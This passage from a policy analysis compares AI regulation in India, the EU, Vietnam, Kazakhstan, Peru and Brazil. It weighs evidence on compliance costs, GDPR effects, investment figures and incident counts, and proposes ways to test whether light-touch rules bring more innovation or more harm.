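All four texts were finished or well advanced before the summit, so they cannot show whether India changed anyone's mind there, but they do show what governments with similar problems wanted. They are not a random sample, because a country that decided against an AI law has no text to examine.

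#### Vietnam

Vietnam passed its law five weeks after India published the Guidelines. Suppose the Bengaluru company wants to sell its loan software in Hanoi. Under the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it would have to:

1. Classify the software as high, medium or low risk, and keep documents that justify the choice if the risk is medium or high.
2. Notify the science ministry of a medium or high classification before launch.
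3. Check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. For systems on a list that the prime minister draws up, an outside body must do this.
4. Manage risks and data quality, keep logs, and make sure that people can intervene.
5. Report serious incidents, and suspend or recall the system if necessary.

Vietnam's AI law is much closer to the EU's approach than to India's. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam took many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act.

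Vietnam went further than the EU in some respects. An ordinary chatbot could count as medium risk if users might mistake it for a person, and its supplier would then have to notify the ministry, which the EU does not require. Vietnam's National Assembly gave systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply, until September 2027 at the latest. Vietnam could therefore enforce its high-risk duties before the EU does, although much depends on detailed rules from the government.

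Vietnam also bans AI-made fake content that could seriously endanger "social order", a phrase vague enough that officials could use the ban against critics. A country can copy the structure of the EU's law without adopting the EU's protections for free speech.

#### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's parliament adopted its AI law on 29 October 2025, a week before India published its Guidelines, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*. Like the EU's AI Act, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bans manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring. It also forbids systems that detect people's emotions without their consent, while the EU bans such systems mainly at work and in education. As in the EU, copyright owners can opt out of AI training with a machine-readable notice.

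Kazakhstan's risk levels resemble the EU's, but it classifies a system by what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. Loan software that unfairly rejected one ethnic group would be running normally, so it might never count as high-risk. Most owners of high-risk systems also need an outside audit only if they want a place on an official list of trusted systems.

Kazakhstan comes closest to India in promoting AI. Its AI law bans some uses of the technology but also creates a national platform where companies can train and test models with the state's computing power and data. A state can therefore restrict AI and subsidise it in a single statute.

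#### Peru and Brazil

Peru did something similar with a 2023 law whose title gives its purpose as promoting AI for economic and social development. Its 2025 implementing decree requires human rights assessments for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. According to Adams and colleagues, the decree covers more areas with binding rules than any other framework in the Global South. Peru thus agreed with India that AI should serve development but, unlike India, concluded that this calls for binding rules.

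Brazil's bill sorts AI systems by risk, based on their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). It would also make developers pay copyright owners, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). This payment requirement is closer to India's proposed compulsory licence than to the EU's opt-out, though India made its proposal a year after the Brazilian Senate's vote.

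Brazil's AI bill was still in the lower house in November 2026. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the law could create the uncertainty it is meant to prevent. The government has added a companion bill to create a national AI supervision system, so the delay does not mean Brazil has chosen India's approach, even though companies in both countries are still waiting for an AI law.

### Imitation and lack of capacity

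Most developing countries have not gone as far as Vietnam or Peru. Adams and colleagues examined 135 countries and 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, labour protection and safety, and counted each area that a country's policies or laws address as one case. In the Global South, 78% of the cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

Developing countries are still writing more rules. In countries that Adams and colleagues also studied for their 2024 edition, the average number of areas covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. But of 76 cases in which protections became enforceable, only nine were in the South. EU law, mainly the AI Act, accounts for 51 of the 67 in the North, and without those the North would lead by only 16 to nine.

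The 78% is weak evidence of support for India's model. The data end on 30 September 2025, five weeks before India published the Guidelines, so none of these countries can have copied them. India had released a draft in January 2025, but voluntary frameworks were already common. A government that wants a light-touch example has several to choose from, including Japan, which also favours voluntary cooperation.

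Many governments may have non-binding frameworks because they lack the means for anything else. In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme blames weak implementation on shortages of money, infrastructure and technical skill. Adams and colleagues counted training courses and workshops as evidence of implementation, and found such evidence in only 45% of the Southern cases. A ministry without the staff to carry out a voluntary policy is unlikely to be able to inspect thousands of AI systems.

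Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI, disagrees that capacity is the main problem. In a second foreword, he argues that these countries lack bargaining power because they must regulate technology they depend on and cannot replace. Peru's example supports his view that these countries know how to write binding rules. But Opp's explanation may still apply to enforcement, since publishing a decree takes far fewer people than checking whether companies obey it.

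India has an active parliament and experienced regulators, so it could legislate on AI, and its drafting committee gave reasons for waiting. Its model is harder to copy in countries without such institutions. The advice to use existing laws is sensible where a central bank can inspect lenders' models, but in a country with a weak financial supervisor and no working data protection authority, it may leave the Bengaluru company's customers with no protection.

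If a government were following India's model, its documents would probably show it reviewing existing laws, giving sector regulators the main role, and postponing a general AI law until it saw evidence of harm. None of the four texts above shows this approach, although Vietnam's gives ministries a role in their own sectors.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) ranks Brazil 11th, India 46th, Vietnam 47th and Kenya 50th, but these rankings do not settle which model is better. India's estimated range runs from 37th to 55th, so its one-place lead over Vietnam is not meaningful, and Vietnam's law came too late to be counted. Brazil ranks high even though it has no general AI law. Adams and colleagues credit it with practical steps, such as a platform for buying AI responsibly and a handbook for officials who use it. This supports India's claim that a country can govern AI without a dedicated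 act, but only if the government does a lot of other work.

### Whether the summit favoured large firms and the US

The researcher Amber Sinha thinks India wasted its chance to lead. *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) describes the summit as a trade event for attracting investment. Sinha cites an Internet Freedom Foundation analysis that found little room in the programme for privacy, discrimination and other rights issues. Sinha also argues that India defined "democratising" AI as giving companies better access to data and computing, which mostly helps a few large firms.

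The investment figures support the criticism that India courted large firms more than the criticism that it put American ones first. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion in investment within two years, but the biggest pledges came from Indian groups. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035.

Critics cite India's decision to join the US-led Pax Silica initiative during the summit as evidence of alignment with the US. Mishra contrasts India with Brazil, which wants clearer duties for large technology companies, and argues that India could have built an alliance of developing countries instead. But Pax Silica is an agreement on supply chains and does not commit India to American views on AI rules. Japan and the UK also belong to it, and they regulate AI in their own ways.

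Sinha's description of India's policy as "US-style AI deregulation" fits the Guidelines better than it fits Indian law. The new deepfake rules, which set a three-hour deadline, took effect on 20 February, while delegates were still in New Delhi. But India hardly presented the rules as part of its model, perhaps because they would have weakened its light-touch message.

Sinha also doubts that the "third way" has much substance. Sinha says India has promised a third way on data protection, digital sovereignty and now AI, and has returned to digital public infrastructure each time. Mishra adds that services linked to Google and Walmart dominate payments on UPI. Public infrastructure can therefore leave a country dependent on foreign companies, although a government that owns the underlying system can still set the terms for using it.

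Supporters see gains in diplomatic influence. Singh and colleagues argue that India proved a developing country can set the agenda and still win the support of the US, China, Russia and the EU. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says in NBC News's *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that the world benefits when AI is not just a race between the US and China. A summit can change what governments discuss long before it changes their laws. The next summit, hosted by Switzerland in 2027, will show whether India's priorities last.

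Some of the evidence against voluntary rules comes from Carnegie India itself. In the same collection as the praise for the summit, Adarsh Ranjan examines India's data centres, whose yearly water use could rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. Many of them are in cities already short of water. India endorsed the summit's voluntary principles on efficient AI, but its own environmental guidelines for data centres are only advisory, and companies can build them without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment. Ranjan wants the government to set conditions before the new centres are built.

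## Measuring whether lighter rules bring more innovation or more harm

The case for light-touch regulation depends on the factual claims that heavy rules slow innovation and that lighter ones do not allow much more harm. Economists have tested the first claim fairly well, though mostly on the EU's data protection law and hardly at all on the AI Act. The second is much harder to test because India, the EU and the US count harm differently and miss a lot of it.

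### Estimates of what the AI Act costs

Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission paid for a cost study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product, as quoted in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*. The largest item is a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and documenting products. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

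The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to estimate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the center had misused its finding that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if the developer did none of the required work already. The center had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe, although CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone reduces the five-year estimate to about €3.1 billion, and it falls further if developers already do some of the testing.

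Ben Mueller, who wrote the larger estimate, said it included the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff left this cost out of their assessment because they believed most AI companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That may be true of medical device makers, but a young company that sells software for screening job applicants is much less likely to have such a system.

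The total also depends on how many AI systems are high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk. In 2026 the appliedAI Institute for Europe used five language models and human reviewers to classify the products of 628 German AI startups. Of the 559 startups it could classify, it classified 25.4% as high-risk. It concluded that the Commission's estimate was too low for this group.

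However, the two percentages measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest product. The startups had 2,451 uses of AI among them, or about four each. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and each startup had four unrelated ones, the share of startups with at least one high-risk use would be:

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%

A health startup's products tend to resemble one another, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, though it could still fall within the Commission's range.

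The European Commission updated its cost figures in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) starts from the original estimate of at most €100 million to €500 million a year for all developers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. It adds 34% if technical standards are not ready.

The 34% came from a survey of companies that had signed up to prepare early for the Act. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, 27% expected 20% to 50%, and the other 40% gave no figure. Officials did not show their calculation, but the answers produce 34% if the companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase:

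0.20 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% + 0.40 × 0% ≈ 34%

Leaving those companies out would raise the average to about 57%. The whole survey had only 44 responses, so neither number is reliable.

The advertised savings are also uncertain. Computer Weekly reported that simpler rules for smaller businesses, including on technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. In the European Commission's table, the documentation relief saves only €2.5 million. Another €222.75 million comes from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Officials calculated this figure by assuming an average cost of €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies. For several other changes, they conceded that they had no reliable evidence of cost.

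### One compliance bill for a small firm and a large one

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's income:

burden = compliance cost ÷ annual turnover

Suppose two companies each sell one high-risk hiring product, and each spends the €216,000 to €319,000 that the Commission's consultants estimated. That is 22% to 32% of annual turnover for a company that takes in €1 million, but only 0.02% to 0.03% for one that takes in €1 billion. The cost might keep the smaller company from hiring two or three engineers but would hardly affect the larger one.

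The example exaggerates the difference somewhat. The consultants assumed a company of 50 people, but one with €1 million in turnover would normally be much smaller and could use the Act's simplified procedures. The larger company would probably sell more than one high-risk product. With 20, it would pay up to €6.4 million, or 0.64% of turnover, and less if they shared a quality management system. Even then, the small company's burden would be dozens of times heavier.

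Many startups have little income, so they pay such costs from investors' money. Startups in the German study had raised a median of €1.4 million to €2.4 million, depending on the risk class. First-year compliance for one product could therefore take roughly 9% to 22% of what a typical startup had raised.

The same problem can arise in India. The Reserve Bank's guidance on models calls for independent validation by lenders of every size, and a small cooperative bank has far fewer loans to spread the cost over than a national bank. Light-touch regulation could still burden small companies if its few strict rules don't account for their size.

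### What companies say they have lost

In the 2025 survey behind *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, a report by the industry group ACT | The App Association, 58% of developers in the EU and UK said that regulation had delayed a launch. The association estimated that delays cost each small technology firm an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. It also found that 62% of small technology firms in the US were actively using AI, compared with 50% in the EU and UK. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had made no such changes.

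A second survey, by the startup organisation DutchBasecamp and a technology industry association, found that 45% of founders had paused or cancelled features, as reported in ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*.

These surveys show that many founders find European regulation expensive, but they are weak evidence about the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties have not started, so they can have delayed only companies that prepared early. The App Association also grouped British firms with EU ones, although the UK has no AI Act. The groups behind both surveys campaign on technology regulation, and the founders could not know how their companies would have done under other rules.

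The German AI Association's estimate has a similar weakness. The association interviewed 23 AI providers, according to *Making digital regulation work*. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports that it put annual operating costs at €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification. But developers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list do not need an outside certifier.

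Uncertainty may be a bigger complaint than cost. When the European Commission asked small companies about their difficulties with the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about what it covered and which rules applied, while only 12% mentioned a lack of resources. Uncertainty can be just as great without an AI law, as Indian startups found with the March 2024 advisory.

### What the GDPR did to investment and apps

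The best evidence that EU rules slow innovation concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Researchers have years of data on its effects and can compare European companies with American ones.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US shortly before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the US, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. The comparison controls for changes that affected both markets equally, such as a worldwide fall in technology shares, but not for a shock that affected only Europe that year. The study also covered too short a period to show whether investors came back.

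Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but Janßen et al. argue that nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also means fewer successes. Developers usually offer the same app worldwide, so the study had no clearly unaffected group for comparison and relied heavily on the timing of the changes.

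A third study, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng (2024), bears more directly on AI. It used records from a large cloud computing company. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. Demirer and his colleagues calculated that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data. A similar increase would directly affect companies that train AI models, because they need both data and processing.

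These results make it likely that the AI Act will discourage some products, but the effect may be larger or smaller than the GDPR's. The GDPR covers nearly every company that handles personal data, while most of the AI Act's cost falls on a minority of systems. An app developer could also leave the market easily, while a bank that needs credit scores could not. But preparing one high-risk product probably costs more than making a simple app comply with the GDPR, so the effect on high-risk products could be larger.

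None of the three studies estimated the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the GDPR did more good than harm. If a third of apps disappeared because they could no longer sell users' locations without asking, some of the lost innovation was in products users would not have agreed to.

The studies may be more useful for predicting the effects of India's data protection act, which resembles the GDPR much more than the AI Act does and is stricter in some ways. India could therefore see investment fall as it did in Europe, even without an AI law.

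### Investment, models and adoption

Supporters of light regulation often point to the American lead in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contains comparable figures on investment and adoption, and its research chapter counts the notable models that Epoch AI, a research group, selected for their performance, influence or historical importance:

| 2025 | India | Europe, including the UK | US |
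|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $4.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $285.9 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies | 108 | 639 | 1,953 |
| Notable AI models | None listed | 2 | 50 |
| Organisations using AI, in a McKinsey survey | 88% (developing markets, including India) | 91% | 90% (North America) |

The gap in investment is large and growing. American investment rose 160% in 2025, compared with 7% in Europe. But a few deals account for much of the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was almost twice Europe's investment for the year and nearly ten times India's.

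Europe received five times as much private AI investment as India, but its economy is much larger. If annual output is about $4 trillion in India, $27 trillion in Europe and $30 trillion in the US, investment was about 0.1% of output in India, 0.08% in Europe and 0.95% in the US. India and Europe have similar shares despite their different rules, and the US share is roughly ten times as large. If light rules were enough to attract capital, India's share should be much higher.

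American investors also put most of their money into the states with the most AI legislation. California received $218 billion in 2025, over 75% of the national total, and passed its frontier model law that September. Colorado came second with $19 billion while its law against algorithmic discrimination was still due to take effect. California already had the companies, engineers and venture capital funds, which apparently mattered more to investors than the prospect of new legal obligations, so these figures don't show that regulation attracts investment.

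China also complicates any simple link between rules and innovation. Stanford HAI lists 30 notable Chinese models for 2025. Since 2023, China has required developers of many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, which is stricter than anything the EU requires before release. India does not appear on the chart of selected countries, although the editors warn that Epoch AI's selection is not a complete count.

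The McKinsey survey shows almost no gap in business adoption, but other surveys give very different numbers. The EU's statistics agency found that only 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Both countries are subject to the same AI Act, so the difference must come mostly from other factors, such as income, skills or firm size.

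Estimates of use by the general population do not show the US ahead either. In late 2025, 44% of people in France and 41.8% in Spain used AI, compared with 28.3% in the US. India has no directly comparable business figure. The Press Information Bureau's summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* puts AI use among Indian startups at nearly 90%, but startups are much more likely than ordinary businesses to use new technology.

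At least four other differences between the countries could explain the pattern in the table:

- Public money. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while European governments committed about $3.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI.
- Talent. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows that the US has the most AI researchers and developers, while India has long lost many more than it gained.
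- Market size. An American company can sell to a rich national market mostly in one language. An Indian company has more potential customers, but they have less to spend and speak many languages.
- Computing power. The US has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. India had made over 38,000 AI chips available at subsidised prices by August 2025.

The chip subsidy makes it especially hard to credit India's light rules for innovation. If an Indian startup grows quickly because the government pays part of its computing bill, a country that copied the Guidelines without the subsidy should not expect the same result.

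### Why records of harm are misleading

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue based largely on news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Comparing countries in such a catalogue is risky because it includes only the cases that someone noticed and reported:

recorded incidents = harmful events × share noticed × share reported × share catalogued

Suppose AI systems wrongly stop benefits for 1,000 families in India and 300 in the US. If the catalogue includes 1% of the Indian cases and 10% of the American cases, it will list 10 from India and 30 from the US. India would look safer even though more than three times as many families were harmed there.

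Reporting is probably uneven in this way. American victims can sue and obtain internal documents, which gives journalists a story. The catalogue's editors will find an English-language report more easily than one in Telugu. Families in Telangana were losing their subsidised rice years before an international news organisation investigated the software.

Reporting rules also bias the comparison. Once the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins in December 2027, its count of recorded incidents will rise even if its AI systems become safer, while India's planned database would still rely on voluntary reports. Someone who compared the totals in 2028 could easily conclude that strict rules had caused more harm.

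#### Fraud and deepfakes

Fraud losses are easier to count because victims can see that money is missing. In 2024 Indians reported losing about 228 billion rupees ($2.7 billion) to cyber fraud, roughly three times as much as in 2023. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in the US that year, and payment fraud in the EU and its closest neighbours came to about €4.2 billion.

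These numbers do not show which country is safest. The American total includes investment scams and fraud against businesses, the European one counts fraudulent payments that banks and other providers recorded, and the Indian one depends on how many victims know about the national complaints system. None separates fraud that used AI from other fraud. They also predate India's Guidelines and the main duties of the AI Act, so they are at best a starting point for later comparison.

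In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, 47% of adults in India said that they or someone they knew had experienced a scam using a cloned voice, compared with an average of 25% across seven countries. This suggests that India has a serious problem, but McAfee sells protection against scams. Some people may also never realise that a convincing voice was fake, while others may mistake a human impersonator for AI.

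Counts of deepfakes mostly measure how hard platforms look for them, as the jump in Meta's restrictions after India's February 2026 rules showed. A government could use the same number as evidence of growing harm, successful enforcement or excessive censorship.

#### Public trust

Indians trust AI more than Americans or Europeans do. A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, found that 76% of people in India were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% in the US and 32% in Germany. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that year, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks.

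The surveys count against the idea that people will trust AI only if a strict law protects them. But they don't show that India's approach created the trust, because both took place before India published the Guidelines. People in other emerging economies also tended to trust AI more than people in rich countries did. Trust can also be misplaced, because people who never hear about wrongful decisions have little reason to worry about them.

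Evidence about what companies do may be more informative than opinion surveys. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research from the past five years, found that existing and expected regulation is a powerful way to secure funding for responsible AI work. Employees who want to test for bias use the legal risk to persuade their managers. Because expected laws also have this effect, the AI Act may already have improved some products. The finding also suggests that India's voluntary measures will work better if companies believe binding rules could follow.

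### What a sound test would look like

To isolate a rule's effect, a researcher should compare similar companies, only some of which must follow it. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) did this in France, where many labour rules start when a company reaches 50 employees. They found that companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. They estimated that these rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%, though mainly by discouraging small improvements.

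The AI Act has size thresholds too. The Commission proposed extending some relief to companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, according to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda*. Commission officials valued the documentation relief at about €2,000 per company, which is probably too little to change companies' decisions. A comparison of companies just above and below this threshold might therefore find no effect, even if the high-risk duties as a whole had a large one.

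The boundary between uses of AI is more promising. Software that scores individuals for loans is high-risk, while software that scores companies is not, although developers need similar data and skills for both. Researchers could count new products of each kind before and after the duties begin in December 2027:

effect = (change in consumer-credit products) − (change in business-credit products)

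Suppose developers launch 20 consumer products in the year before the deadline and 15 in the year after, while launches of business products fall from 20 to 19. Launches of consumer products would probably also have fallen by one without the duties, for example because of a recession. The estimated effect of the duties is therefore −5 − (−1), or four fewer consumer products.

The postponement allows a second test. On 19 November 2025, developers of high-risk systems learned that they might get at least another year to prepare, while developers of low-risk systems gained almost nothing. If compliance costs had been discouraging investors, funding for high-risk startups should have risen relative to funding for low-risk ones. The appliedAI Institute for Europe has a baseline from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, when high-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average and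 low-risk ones €5.7 million. That average depends heavily on a few very successful companies, so researchers would also need the median and a much larger sample than 142 high-risk startups.

Both tests could give distorted results. Developers may rush to launch products before December 2027 because systems already on the market by then escape most of the duties, which would make the following year look worse than it is. Investors may also move money from consumer credit to business credit, which would improve the comparison group and exaggerate the loss.

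A full test must measure harm as carefully as innovation. Supervisors in Mumbai, Munich and Denver could each take a sample of real loan applications, change only the names, and rerun them through lenders' models. This would show how often a name associated with a minority lowers the score, without waiting for complaints. It would miss some forms of discrimination, but the results would be comparable across the three countries.

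India could build such a test into its own rules. Suppose the government required officials to check a computer's match before cancelling a ration card. It could introduce the rule in randomly chosen districts a year before the others. It could then compare how many eligible families lost their rations, to see whether the rule prevented harm, and how long officials took to handle each case, to see how much it slowed the service.
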